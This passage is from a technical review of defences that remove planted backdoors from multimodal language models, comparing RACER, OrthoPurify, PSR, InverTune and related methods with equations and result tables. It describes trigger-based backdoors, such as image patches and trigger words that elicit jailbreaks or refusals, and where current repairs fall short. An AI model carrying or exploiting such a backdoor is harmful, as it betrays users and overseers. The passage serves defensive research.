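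A larger penalty weight might have helped the baseline. It did worst on refusals, the objective for which CROW originally needed a larger weight, and it preserved VQA accuracy well, so it probably had room for a stronger penalty. Wei and colleagues point out that all versions used the same limit on the perturbation, so a more powerful search can't explain RACER's advantage. But this doesn't rule out the possibility that the baseline's penalty was too weak.

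The deep window also changes the strength of the penalty. The loss is an average over layer pairs, so leaving some out increases the weight on the rest. In a 28-layer Qwen model, starting at layer 14 instead of the beginning doubles the weight on each remaining pair. Wei and colleagues present this concentration as one purpose of the window. A larger $\alpha$ would also strengthen the penalty on deep layers, but it would do the same to early ones.

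Still, raising $\alpha$ can't reproduce everything RACER does. To penalise text disturbances as strongly as RACER does in LLaVA-1.5, the baseline would need a consistency weight about 62 times as large. It would then penalise visual disturbances about 58 times as strongly as RACER does, which might seriously damage the model's handling of images. Separate weights give the defender more control, but the experiments don't establish how much of the gap a well-tuned baseline could close.

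### Do real triggers lie within the bound?

The mathematical case for RACER rests on a limit on how far hidden states can turn. The total turn across several layers can't exceed the sum of the turns between adjacent layers, so

$$\angle\big(H_t^{(l_0)}, H_t^{(l_1)}\big) \leq \sum_{l \in W} \arccos\big(1 - I_t^{(l)}\big)$$

where $l_0$ and $l_1$ are the first and last layers in the window and $\angle$ is the angle between two hidden states. Reducing the inconsistency at every layer lowers this limit.

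The inequality is correct but weak over many layers. An inconsistency of 0.01 corresponds to a turn of about 8.1 degrees. LLaVA-1.5's window has 22 layer pairs, so an inconsistency of 0.01 at each pair would allow a total turn of about 178 degrees, almost a complete reversal. To guarantee a total below 30 degrees, the inconsistency would have to stay below about 0.0003 at every pair.

RACER also controls the average inconsistency across tokens rather than the inconsistency of each token. Wei and colleagues use Markov's inequality to show that a low average limits the share of tokens that can turn sharply, but the bound doesn't identify those tokens. If one of 40 text tokens turned by 53 degrees between two layers and the other 39 didn't turn at all, the average inconsistency would be just 0.01. If that token is the last before the answer, changing it alone may be enough for the backdoor to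 work.

The argument also applies only to perturbations within $\epsilon$ of a clean input, and the search only approximates the worst one. Wei and colleagues acknowledge the limit on distance, saying that the training suppresses trigger-induced shifts that fall within the same neighbourhood. They report neither $\epsilon$ nor how far real triggers move the input vectors, so readers can't tell whether their triggers stay within $\epsilon$.

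This would be easy to measure for image triggers in LLaVA-1.5 because the number of visual tokens is fixed. Researchers could subtract the original image's vectors from those of the image with the patch and compare the largest difference with $\epsilon$. A trigger word is harder to fit into the theory because inserting it makes the sequence longer and moves every later token. The closest equivalent is to compare the question containing the trigger with one that has a harmless word in its place. The perturbation would then have to turn the harmless word's vector into the trigger's.

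RACER might work even if real triggers lie outside the limit, since a better search for the worst perturbation made little difference in the ablations. In the text-only experiments, CROW even removed most of the insult backdoor without any perturbation. Penalising sharp turns on ordinary inputs evidently changes how a model responds to inputs it never saw during repair.

Iwahana and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They planted two jailbreak backdoors with different triggers in the same text-only model and compared how each trigger changed the hidden states. In the middle and later layers, the changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 when the triggers were of the same kind, such as two unusual strings. When one was a string and the other a writing style or sentence structure, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8.

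Perhaps a repair doesn't need to imitate a trigger at the input, as long as its perturbations disturb the later layers in a similar way. Nobody has compared RACER's perturbations with those of real triggers, and both backdoors in this experiment had the same objective.

### Choosing the settings without a trigger

A defender using RACER has to choose where the window starts and how much weight to give the text. Wei and colleagues set both by hand for each base model and used the same values against all 12 of that model's backdoors. That is better than adjusting the method to each attack, but their tests of different settings rely on attack success rates, which a real defender can't calculate because they have no triggered inputs.

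Clean utility is a poor guide for choosing the text weight or the window. VQA accuracy gradually fell as the text weight increased, so a defender who looked only at accuracy would choose a low weight, which leaves many backdoors in place. Utility followed no consistent pattern as the window moved. The number of search steps is much easier to choose, since 15, 20 and 25 steps gave similar results on all three models.

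Good settings for one model don't necessarily suit another. In LLaVA-1.5, the text weight of 3 used for the Qwen models left text-insertion backdoors working 20.1% of the time on average, compared with 6.4% at a weight of 4. The best starting point for the window also differed. Wei and colleagues reply that each value they chose lies within a range that works. They acknowledge as limitations that the settings must be chosen by hand and that they tested only models with about seven billion parameters.

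They propose choosing the settings automatically from the model's inconsistency on clean inputs. This would suit a defender, who has clean inputs, but the disturbance to be removed appears when the trigger is present. Clean inputs might show how a particular architecture normally behaves without revealing which layers or tokens the backdoor uses.

A defender could instead plant a known backdoor in a copy of the suspect model and use it for testing. Iwahana and colleagues plant such a "dummy" backdoor as part of a different repair, then fine-tune the model to respond properly to the dummy trigger, which also weakens the unknown backdoor. In Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the success rates of the three jailbreak backdoors that CROW had failed to remove to 1.0%, 7.1% and 2.0%. But the dummy has to share the attacker's objective. A dummy that made the model insult users did little to remove a jailbreak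 backdoor.

With RACER, the defender would use the dummy backdoor only to choose settings. They would repair copies of the model with different settings and keep those that removed the dummy without reducing clean utility too much. Since one configuration per model worked against a range of triggers, settings chosen this way might also work against the unknown trigger, though nobody has tried this. The defender would need dummies with several objectives, because settings that nearly eliminate one type of backdoor can leave another working. In Qwen2.5-VL, weighting image and text equally reduced the success rate of text-insertion backdoors to 5.1%, but refusal backdoors still worked 81.3% of the time.

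## Can the backdoor be edited out of the weights?

A defender can edit many image-triggered backdoors out of a multimodal model's weights, but needs a trusted copy of the weights from before fine-tuning. Two recent methods, OrthoPurify and Perturb-Select-Restore (PSR), compare a suspect projector with its pretrained original and undo part of the difference. Each cut the success rate of 24 backdoors to below 2%, usually with little loss of performance on clean inputs. Nobody has tested either method on text triggers, and neither can remove a backdoor that was already in the pretrained weights.

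These methods directly change the weights that produce the hidden states, mostly those in the projector, while adversarial fine-tuning relies on further training to find better weights.

### Undoing part of the fine-tuning

Both methods start from the weight update, the difference between the suspect weights and the pretrained ones:

$$\Delta W_{bd} = W_{bd} - W_{pre}$$

If the pretrained weights are clean, this difference contains the whole backdoor. It also contains everything useful that the model learned during fine-tuning, so undoing all of it is a poor solution. When Liu and colleagues, who developed PSR, reset the projector's target layers to their pretrained weights in a backdoored Qwen3-VL, no attack succeeded, but the model's CIDEr score was only 68.8. Resetting just 30% of the channels in those layers kept the score between 123.0 and 126.1.

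The idea of restoring only some of the weights comes from work on text classifiers. In *Fine-mixing*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced a random share of a backdoored BERT model's weights with the originals, then fine-tuned the mixture on 64 clean examples. They also reset the vectors of 200 suspicious words. On a set of film reviews, seven backdoors that had worked every time now worked 16.6% of the time on average, while accuracy fell from 91.7% to 89.5%. After fine-tuning without the mixing step, all seven still worked every time.

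### How OrthoPurify finds the backdoor

OrthoPurify, the method from Yang and colleagues, undoes the update only for certain directions in a layer's input. To find them, it uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part takes the input's component along one direction, $v_i$, multiplies it by a strength, $\sigma_i$, and adds the result to the output along $u_i$. The input directions are at right angles to one another. The strongest parts show which kinds of input the fine-tuned layer treats most differently from the original.

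Principal angles measure how much two sets of directions overlap. The first is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from the space spanned by each set. Each later angle is between the closest pair at right angles to all the earlier pairs. An angle near 0 degrees means that both updates changed the layer's response to that direction, while an angle near 90 degrees means that only one did.

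Yang and colleagues compared the five strongest directions in backdoored and healthy versions of LLaVA-1.5's projector. For all six attacks, most of the angles between the two sets of directions were below 30 degrees, but one was above 70. The strengths $\sigma_i$ were almost the same in both versions, so the backdoor had turned part of the update away from the ordinary task without making the update larger. Yang and colleagues call this direction hijacking.

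A defender doesn't have a healthy fine-tuned model for comparison, so OrthoPurify builds a rough substitute. It trains the pretrained projector for eight steps on 64 clean examples. The result is far from fully trained, but OrthoPurify needs only the directions of its update, and these settle quickly. Yang and colleagues support this with a bound on the angle $\Theta$ between the directions found after $T$ steps and those of the average gradient:

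$$\sin\Theta = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}\,(\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1})}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the weakest direction kept and $\sigma_{k+1}$ is the strength of the strongest direction left out, both measured on the average gradient. The estimate is more accurate with more steps or a larger gap between the two strengths. The argument relies on the gradients being independent samples from a fixed distribution, which is a reasonable assumption only for a short run. In practice, two steps were enough to find hijacked directions with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to those found using a real healthy model.

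For each weight matrix, OrthoPurify takes the ten strongest directions of the suspect update and the ten strongest of the reference update. It treats any direction with a principal angle above 50 degrees as hijacked, collects these directions as the columns of a matrix $D$, and calculates

$$W_{pur} = W_{bd} - \Delta W_{bd}\, D D^\top$$

The product $DD^\top$ picks out the part of an input that lies along the hijacked directions. The repaired layer maps that part exactly as the pretrained layer does, because $W_{pur}D = W_{pre}D$, and it maps the part at right angles to those directions as the fine-tuned layer does.

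A two-by-two example shows the calculation, keeping one direction per update instead of ten. Suppose that

$$W_{pre} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{bd} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & -0.3 \\ 0.1 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W_{bd} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & -0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The update has its largest effect on the input $(0, 1)$, changing the output by a vector of length 0.67, compared with 0.22 for $(1, 0)$. Its strongest direction is therefore $(0, 1)$. If the strongest direction of the reference update is about $(0.98, 0.17)$, the angle between them is 80 degrees, well above the threshold. With $D = (0, 1)^\top$, the repair gives

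$$W_{pur} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & -0.3 \\ 0.1 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.3 \\ 0 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The input $(1, 0)$ still produces $(1.2, 0.1)$, as it did after fine-tuning. The input $(0, 1)$ produces $(0, 1)$ again.

### Results on 24 backdoors

Yang and colleagues tested OrthoPurify on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, using two tasks: captioning images and answering questions about them. Four of the six attacks used a patch, a blended image, a warped image or an invisible pattern that differs from image to image. The other two were TrojVLM and VLOOD. The attack success rate fell to 0% in all 24 combinations of model, task and attack. The table gives averages over the six attacks, with CIDEr as the clean score for captions and VQA accuracy for questions.

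| Model and task | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Clean score before | Clean score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, captions | 96.0 | 0 | 120.8 | 126.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, questions | 97.5 | 0 | 72.2 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-VL, captions | 99.1 | 0 | 62.8 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, questions | 99.0 | 0 | 84.1 | 83.5 |

The repair took 46 seconds on one graphics processor for a patch backdoor in LLaVA-1.5. Fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples took about 25 minutes on two graphics processors, and the attack still worked 98.4% of the time afterward.

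The repair works across a fairly wide range of settings. In tests with four attacks on LLaVA-1.5 captions, any threshold from 30 to 70 degrees gave an attack success rate of zero, as did a reference model trained on only eight examples. The number of directions matters more, since several backdoors survived with three per matrix and none survived with ten or more. Yang and colleagues recommend using the largest number that doesn't reduce clean utility, which a defender can measure without knowing any triggers.

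### Do the hijacked directions carry the backdoor?

In LLaVA-1.5, undoing the update along the hijacked directions stopped every attack. Keeping only that part of the update left the attacks with a low success rate. The hijacked directions are therefore necessary for the backdoor but not sufficient for it to work reliably. Yang and colleagues think the backdoor also uses the ordinary part of the update to produce the attacker's text.

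Undoing any part of the update might have disrupted the backdoor, so they also removed the same number of directions chosen in other ways. One version chose them at random from the same ten, and another chose those most similar to the reference. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 captions, with the random figures averaged over five draws:

| Attack | Directions removed | ASR, hijacked removed (%) | ASR, random removed (%) | ASR, most similar removed (%) |
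|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 3 | 0 | 70.7 | 83.8 |
| Blended image | 5 | 0 | 58.5 | 72.1 |
| Warped image | 4 | 0 | 60.2 | 0 |
| Invisible pattern | 6 | 0 | 36.9 | 0 |
| TrojVLM | 5 | 0 | 60.0 | 93.4 |
| VLOOD | 7 | 0 | 42.7 | 4.5 |

The random draws gave erratic results. For TrojVLM, they averaged 60.0% with a standard deviation of 49.0, which is what three complete failures and two complete successes would produce. This would happen if one or two directions carried most of the backdoor and each draw either included or missed them. Removing the most similar directions also stopped the warped-image and invisible-pattern attacks, but CIDEr scores were 9 to 16 points lower than after removing the hijacked directions.

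These experiments give better causal evidence than we have for layer-wise inconsistency, because they change specific parts of the update and compare the effects with those of changing other parts of the same size. Still, they involve three to seven directions per attack, more than the single outlier in the original comparison. Some of these directions are probably harmless ones that the reference model didn't learn in eight steps.

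A large angle doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor either. OrthoPurify found directions to remove in all four backdoor-free models that Yang and colleagues tested. Three scored slightly higher after the removal, but LLaVA-1.5's VQA accuracy fell from 71.0% to 66.9%.

Yang and colleagues also measured how much of the update along the hijacked directions remained after each defence. They divided the squared size of that part of the update after the defence by its squared size before. The ratio was at most 0.17 after OrthoPurify, but at least 0.93 after clean fine-tuning and pruning.

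This ratio doesn't reliably show whether an attack still works. On LLaVA-1.5 captions, fine-pruning cut the patch trigger's success rate to 0.6% but left nearly all of the hijacked part in place, so the backdoor may have been dormant rather than gone. Yang and colleagues also trained the repaired models on new poisoned examples. After pruning, about 50 examples restored high success rates, while after OrthoPurify the success rate rose much more slowly.

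There is separate evidence from image classifiers that a single direction can carry a backdoor. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, averaged the difference between a model's hidden states for images with and without the trigger. They then removed this direction, $r$, from what each layer could write into the hidden state:

$$W_{new} = W - r r^\top W$$

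Across 33 backdoored classifiers, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The edit failed only for a blended trigger on the CIFAR-100 dataset. The experiment requires the trigger, so Karayalçin and colleagues present it as a way to study backdoors, not as a defence.

### Editing beyond the projector

OrthoPurify can be applied to any weight matrix that has a pretrained original. Yang and colleagues planted patch and TrojVLM backdoors in LLaVA-1.5-7B, each in two ways, once by training the vision encoder and projector together and once by training the whole model. All four backdoors worked every time before repair. None worked afterwards, and CIDEr fell in only one case, by about two points.

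BadVision, an attack from *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025), changes only the vision encoder and makes LLaVA misinterpret images that contain the trigger. OrthoPurify also reduced this attack's success rate, from 96.9% to 6.8%. Some of the remaining 6.8% isn't caused by the backdoor, because 2.7% of clean images also met the test's criterion for success.

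All these attacks used image triggers. A trigger word bypasses the projector, so a backdoor that depends on one must be in the language model. OrthoPurify could edit those weights too, but its success against image triggers doesn't show that it would find the right directions for a trigger word.

### How PSR chooses what to restore

PSR starts from a different observation, that changing the weights can raise the loss more in a backdoored projector than in a healthy one. Liu and colleagues call this projection fragility. They changed each weight in LLaVA-1.5's projector by up to a fixed percentage, choosing the changes that most increased the loss on clean examples. At limits of up to 10%, the loss rose more in projectors with a patch, blended-image or TrojVLM backdoor than in a healthy one. This test measured the sensitivity of each projector as a whole, so it doesn't show that the most sensitive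 parts contain the backdoor.

To decide which parts to restore, PSR scores the output channels of each projector layer. A channel is one number in the layer's output, produced by one row of the weight matrix and one bias value. PSR temporarily replaces each channel's output $u_i$ with

$$\tilde{u}_i = u_i\, \theta_i\, (1 + \delta_i)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the channel's score, between 0 and 1, and $\delta_i$ is a perturbation of at most 0.016 in either direction. All scores start at 1. In each round, PSR takes two steps to find perturbations $\delta^*$ that increase the clean loss $L$. It then adjusts the scores to reduce

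$$L(\theta, \delta^*) + 0.5\, L(\theta, 0) + 0.006 \sum_i \theta_i$$

The last term pulls every score towards zero. The clean loss counteracts this for channels the model needs, but less for fragile ones, because a high score also increases the damage the perturbation can do. The projector's own weights stay fixed throughout.

After 1,000 rounds on 256 clean examples, PSR restores the weights and biases of the lowest-scoring 30% of channels in each layer to their pretrained values. In a layer with 4,096 output channels, it restores 1,229 rows of the weight matrix. This undoes fine-tuning for certain outputs of a layer, rather than for certain inputs as OrthoPurify does.

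Liu and colleagues tested the same two models, two tasks and six kinds of attack as Yang and colleagues. After PSR, no backdoor worked more than 1.70% of the time. CIDEr never fell by more than 4.7 points, and VQA accuracy never fell by more than two points except with VLOOD. The two papers' clean scores aren't directly comparable, because their starting values differ widely even for nominally identical models and attacks.

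In tests against four attacks on Qwen3-VL captioning, PSR worked best when it restored channels in both main layers of each projector module. Qwen3-VL's projector has several of these modules, which feed image features into the language model at different depths. When PSR restored channels only in the first layer of each module, the attacks still succeeded 82.7% to 97.5% of the time. They succeeded 31.3% to 67.0% of the time when it restored only the second, and at most 1.7% when it restored both.

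Liu and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is spread across the layers. But repairing both layers also restores about twice as many channels as repairing one. They could separate the two effects by restoring 60% of the channels in one layer and comparing the result with restoring 30% in each layer.

Restoring more channels lowered the attack success rate further and gradually reduced CIDEr. The pretrained values also matter. When Liu and colleagues set the same channels to zero instead, none of the four attacks worked, but CIDEr fell to between 97.4 and 118.3.

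### Does it matter which channels are restored?

Restoring pretrained weights might weaken a backdoor even if the defender chose the channels at random. Liu and colleagues tested this using the same number of channels. They also restored the channels with the largest weights, an adaptation of the pruning method CLP. The table gives average attack success rates over the six attacks, in per cent.

| Model and task | No repair | Random channels | Largest weights | PSR |
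|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, captions | 96.1 | 12.9 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, questions | 98.6 | 12.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-VL, captions | 94.5 | 41.0 | 26.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL, questions | 93.6 | 8.0 | 13.4 | 0.2 |

In LLaVA-1.5, random restoration sometimes worked as well as PSR. The patch trigger still worked on 0.7% of captions after random restoration, compared with 0.8% after PSR, and VLOOD still worked on 1.2% of questions, compared with 1.4%. Random restoration was much less reliable against other attacks, and the warped-image trigger still worked on 53.0% of questions.

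Using PSR's scores to choose which weights to restore makes the clearest difference on Qwen3-VL captions, where restoring randomly chosen weights left attack success rates of 16.4% to 67.8%. So most of the reduction in LLaVA-1.5 comes from restoring pretrained weights, however they are chosen, but PSR's way of choosing them makes the repair dependable.

Results from Fine-mixing are also a reason for caution about selecting which weights to restore. Zhang and colleagues compared restoring random weights with restoring weights chosen by how much fine-tuning had changed them. Random restoration left a lower average attack success rate on all three sets of reviews. On the film reviews, the rate was 16.6% with random restoration and 25.4% with selected weights.

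### Would a new model do just as well?

A defender who has the pretrained weights and a small set of clean examples could also discard the suspect model and fine-tune the pretrained one on those examples, which would avoid the attacker's update. Editing the suspect model is worthwhile only if it keeps abilities that the clean examples couldn't teach.

Models repaired with Fine-mixing were clearly more accurate on the film reviews than BERT fine-tuned on the 64 clean examples alone, at 89.5% compared with 76.1%. A model trained on the full clean dataset reached 92.3%.

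Neither OrthoPurify's nor PSR's evaluation includes this comparison, although OrthoPurify builds such a model as its reference. The comparison would be especially useful for Qwen3-VL, which has a CIDEr score of 68.8 with fully restored weights. Yang and colleagues point out that Qwen3-VL normally writes longer captions than the short ones CIDEr uses for comparison. Brief training on a few hundred short captions might therefore close much of the gap, although the score seems to show that fine-tuning taught the model a great deal.

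### When repair reduces clean utility

The VLOOD attack caused the largest losses of utility. OrthoPurify lowered the VQA accuracy of the LLaVA-1.5 model with this backdoor from 70.2% to 61.4%. In Qwen3-VL, the attack had already reduced CIDEr to 25.0, and OrthoPurify did not change it. Yang and colleagues argue that a user would reject such a visibly damaged model anyway.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, VLOOD reduced LLaVA-1.5's VQA accuracy to 41.6%, and repairing the model with PSR reduced it further to 26.6%. Their adaptation of fine-pruning did better in this case, with 40.2% accuracy and a 0.3% attack success rate. It restores the least active channels and then trains the others on clean data, which may explain why it preserved more of the model's ability.

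Clean training after PSR might help in the same way, but it can also revive a backdoor that an edit has only weakened, as happened after magnitude pruning.

Using the wrong kind of clean examples can also make a repair do more harm to caption quality. Yang and colleagues built versions of OrthoPurify's reference model from a different set of captioned photographs, shorter captions, or short answers to questions. The patch and TrojVLM attacks on LLaVA-1.5 captions still failed every time. However, the CIDEr score of the model with the patch backdoor fell from 121.5 to about 112 with either alternative set of captions, whereas matching examples had raised it to 125.9. With a poor reference, the repair presumably removes useful directions along with the hijacked ones.

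Captions and VQA scores might miss other kinds of damage. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) used a known trigger to edit backdoors out of text-only models. Removing only the backdoor's direction made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests, because that direction overlapped with the directions involved in refusing. Their method, NEEDLE, therefore keeps four refusal directions fixed while removing the backdoor.

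Editing the projector doesn't change the language model's own weights, so this damage seems less likely. It could matter more when OrthoPurify edits the whole model. Neither Yang's nor Liu's team tested whether the repaired models still refused harmful requests.

### The need for clean pretrained weights

Both methods assume that the pretrained weights are clean. If a backdoor was already present in them and fine-tuning did not change it, it appears in both $W_{bd}$ and $W_{pre}$ and cancels out of the weight update. OrthoPurify would therefore not find it, and PSR would copy weights from one backdoored model into another.

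Zhang and colleagues assume that weights from a model's official source are clean. That is reasonable when an unknown person has fine-tuned a well-known model, but not when an attacker may have poisoned the pretraining data. The defender also has to know exactly which model the suspect one came from and be able to obtain it.

According to *BackFlush* (2026), several methods that mix or merge weights share the drawback of needing a verified clean model with a compatible architecture. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, relax this requirement by merging a backdoored language model with other models of the same type. They report that this can greatly weaken the backdoor even if the other models aren't entirely secure. One plausible reason is that models from different sources are unlikely to share a trigger.

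A defender who knows the trigger can do without the pretrained weights. NEEDLE needs no clean reference model. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, deliberately strengthen the backdoor to find out which weights it uses. They fine-tune the suspect model further on triggered examples paired with the attacker's output, then subtract the resulting change:

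$$\hat{\theta}_c = \theta_b - \alpha\,(\theta_{b+t} - \theta_b)$$

Here $\theta_b$ is the suspect model's weights, $\theta_{b+t}$ is its weights after the extra training, and $\alpha$ controls how much to subtract. In nine tests on CLIP, the image-text model that LLaVA's vision encoder comes from, 2,000 triggered examples were enough to reduce the average attack success rate to 2% or less.

When the trigger is unknown, Abdelraheem and colleagues first reconstruct a substitute trigger from the model. This is probably harder for a model that writes free text, because the defender doesn't know what output to look for.

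### Editing and adversarial fine-tuning compared

Like RACER, from Wei and colleagues, neither editing method needs to know the trigger or the attacker's goal. The three methods' other requirements differ:

| | RACER | OrthoPurify | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean examples | 100 | 64 | 256 |
| Pretrained weights | Not needed | Needed for every part edited | Needed for the projector |
| Parts changed | Model weights, by further training | Projector in the main tests; also the vision encoder or whole model | 30% of output channels in each target layer of the projector |
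| Triggers tested | Image, text and combined | Image | Image |

Of the three methods, only RACER has relevant evidence for a model of unknown origin or one whose trigger might be a word. If the defender has the original weights and suspects an image trigger in the projector, OrthoPurify is faster, needs fewer examples, and worked on both models with its default settings.

Nobody has run RACER, OrthoPurify and PSR on the same backdoored models, so their success rates don't show which is best at removing backdoors. RACER's average of 1.1% includes text triggers, in models whose language model and projector had both been trained on poisoned data. OrthoPurify's main tests and all of PSR's used image triggers, with the backdoor in the projector alone.

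## Does the repair depend on which part of the model holds the backdoor?

The repair depends on which part holds the backdoor because it has to change or block the weights that link the trigger to the attacker's response. Those weights can be in the vision encoder, the projector or the language model. The damage a repair can do also differs by part. A changed vision encoder can produce features that the projector wasn't trained on, a changed projector can distort the image information passed to the language model, and a changed language model can lose general abilities or safety training. Repair methods exist for all three parts, but researchers have tested most of the encoder and language model methods on models other than multimodal language models.

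### Vision encoder

LLaVA's vision encoder comes from CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's vector with the vectors for a list of labels and picks the closest label. A backdoor in the image encoder moves the vector of any picture containing the trigger towards the vector for the attacker's chosen label, such as "mushroom".

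Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InverTune*, repair such an encoder in three steps. The first is to find the attacker's label. They compute one small change that, when added to any picture, makes the encoder misclassify as many pictures as possible. In a healthy encoder, the most common wrong label varies from run to run. In a backdoored one, the errors favour the attacker's label, because the backdoor has made it the easiest wrong answer to reach. InverTune picks the label whose share of the predictions rises most:

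$$y_t = \arg\max_y \big(P_{\text{adv}}(y) - P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big)$$

Here $P_{\text{adv}}(y)$ and $P_{\text{clean}}(y)$ are the shares of changed and unchanged pictures that receive label $y$. With BadCLIP, an attack designed for CLIP, the share for "mushroom" rose by 97.2 percentage points and the runner-up, "agaric", by 2.1. With an image-warping trigger, the top label rose by 26.4 points and the runner-up by 26.0.

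In the second step, InverTune reconstructs a trigger by optimising a pattern and a mask that controls where the pattern covers the picture. It aims to make pictures match the attacker's label while changing them as little as possible. The reconstructed trigger doesn't have to look like the real one. Across six attacks, the reconstructed triggers worked on 75.6% to 90.8% of pictures.

In the third step, InverTune finds the neurons whose average output changes most when the reconstructed trigger is present. It trains only those neurons, minimising

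$$\sum_{i \in C} \lVert a_i - a_i' \rVert_2^2 + 0.5\, \lVert S - S_0 \rVert_2^2$$

where $C$ is the set of affected neurons, and $a_i$ and $a_i'$ are the outputs of neuron $i$ without and with the trigger. $S$ is the similarity between clean pictures and their labels, and $S_0$ is its value before the repair. The first term makes the neurons ignore the trigger, and the second preserves CLIP's ordinary behaviour. Without the second term, accuracy on clean pictures fell to 0.12%.

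On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, InverTune cut BadCLIP's success rate from 98.4% to 0.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 58.3% to 55.3%. With InverTune, the other five attacks succeeded about 1% of the time or less. BadCLIP still succeeded 86.0% of the time after clean fine-tuning on 500,000 image-text pairs. InverTune used 50,000 pictures, a tenth as many, but still far more than the few hundred examples that OrthoPurify, PSR or RACER needs.

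The repair depends on reconstructing the trigger well. When Sun and colleagues deliberately gave InverTune an unrelated label, "bee", BadCLIP still worked 78.9% of the time. With the related label "agaric", it worked only 1.0% of the time, nearly as good a result as with the correct label. When they replaced the reconstructed trigger with the general perturbation from the first step, the attack worked 54.3% of the time. At least for this kind of training, a perturbation that leads to the attacker's label can't adequately replace one that is close to the trigger.

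Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* that CLIP is vulnerable to backdoors because it encodes many details its predictions don't need, so a trigger can easily change its features. Without looking for a trigger, their method adds trainable vectors, called prompts, inside the image encoder and leaves CLIP's own weights unchanged. They train the prompts on a few labelled pictures from the task the model will perform. One loss rewards correct labels, and another pushes the features in deeper layers away from their original values, so that mainly the features useful for the task remain.

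The prompts amount to only 0.27% of CLIP's parameters. On ImageNet, the BadCLIP attack succeeded 99.83% of the time without a defence and 89.70% after CleanCLIP, an earlier method that fine-tunes the whole model. Zhang and colleagues' prompts reduced the success rate to 2.76% while preserving accuracy on clean images. But the backdoor is still in CLIP's weights, so it works again for anyone who loads the model without the prompts.

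Both teams report results for CLIP on its own, not for a multimodal language model built on it. CLIP classifies an image from a single vector, while LLaVA uses hundreds, one for each small area of the image. A repair could therefore correct CLIP's single vector and still leave a trace of the trigger in the vectors LLaVA uses.

The projector is another difficulty because it was trained on the encoder's original features. InverTune preserves the similarity between pictures and labels, but the features themselves may still change. The prompts are designed to move features away from their original values while keeping what a classification task needs. A model that answers open questions may also need information about colours, counts, printed words and background objects. After either repair, a defender would probably have to retrain the projector, then check captions and answers as well as labels.

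The closest evidence from a complete model is for OrthoPurify, which removed backdoors from LLaVA's encoder when it had the original weights.

### Projector

The weights that hold a backdoor in the projector also connect images with words, so removing one can damage the other.

In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in the projector of PandaGPT, which accepts images, audio and text. They poisoned the projector using only images, but specially optimised inputs of all three kinds could then produce the attacker's response at least 99.2% of the time.

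They tried to repair the projector using clean captioned photographs. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded for each kind of input. The caption score is SPICE, which measures how well a caption matches the right objects, properties and relationships. This score was 0.185 before the repair.

| Repair | Caption score | ASR, image | ASR, audio | ASR, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 5 passes through the data | 0.188 | 98.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
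| Fine-tuning, 20 passes | 0.188 | 81.0 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| Fine-pruning, 20% removed | 0.173 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| Fine-pruning, 30% removed | 0.171 | 96.2 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Fine-pruning, 40% removed | 0.165 | 4.0 | 15.0 | 25.0 |

Fine-tuning preserved caption quality but hardly weakened the backdoor. Its small effect was mostly on images, perhaps because the clean examples were photographs. A defender who repairs a model using one kind of input can't assume that the repair also works for other kinds.

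Pruning 40% of the projector weakened the attack substantially and lowered the caption score by about 11%. That loss might be acceptable, but a defender wouldn't know to prune that far. Between 30% and 40%, the attack's success rate for images fell by 92 points, while the caption score fell by only 0.006. Defenders without triggered inputs would see quality decline gradually, with no sign of where the backdoor stopped working, so most would probably stop pruning too early.

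The high success rates after fine-tuning don't prove that the backdoor survived, because these attacks use optimised inputs rather than a fixed patch. When Wang and colleagues optimised inputs against a healthy projector, they obtained the target response 81.5% of the time with images, 98.5% with audio and 99.2% with text. Some of the success after fine-tuning could therefore come from these models' general weakness to optimised inputs, which no backdoor repair is designed to remove.

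OrthoPurify and PSR did much better on projectors, usually with little loss of quality, but they were tested on ordinary image triggers with the pretrained weights available. Nobody has tried them on this attack, which changes the weights only slightly. After poisoning with images, the projector's weights had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with those of a clean projector.

If the vision encoder and language model come from trusted sources, the defender could also discard the projector and train a new one. Wang and colleagues put LLaVA-1.5's projector at about 21 million weights, far below 1% of the language model's size. The original training used about 600,000 examples, followed by another 700,000 for instruction tuning. That is much more data than a repair requires, but a new projector trained on clean data can't inherit a backdoor from the old one.

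### Language model

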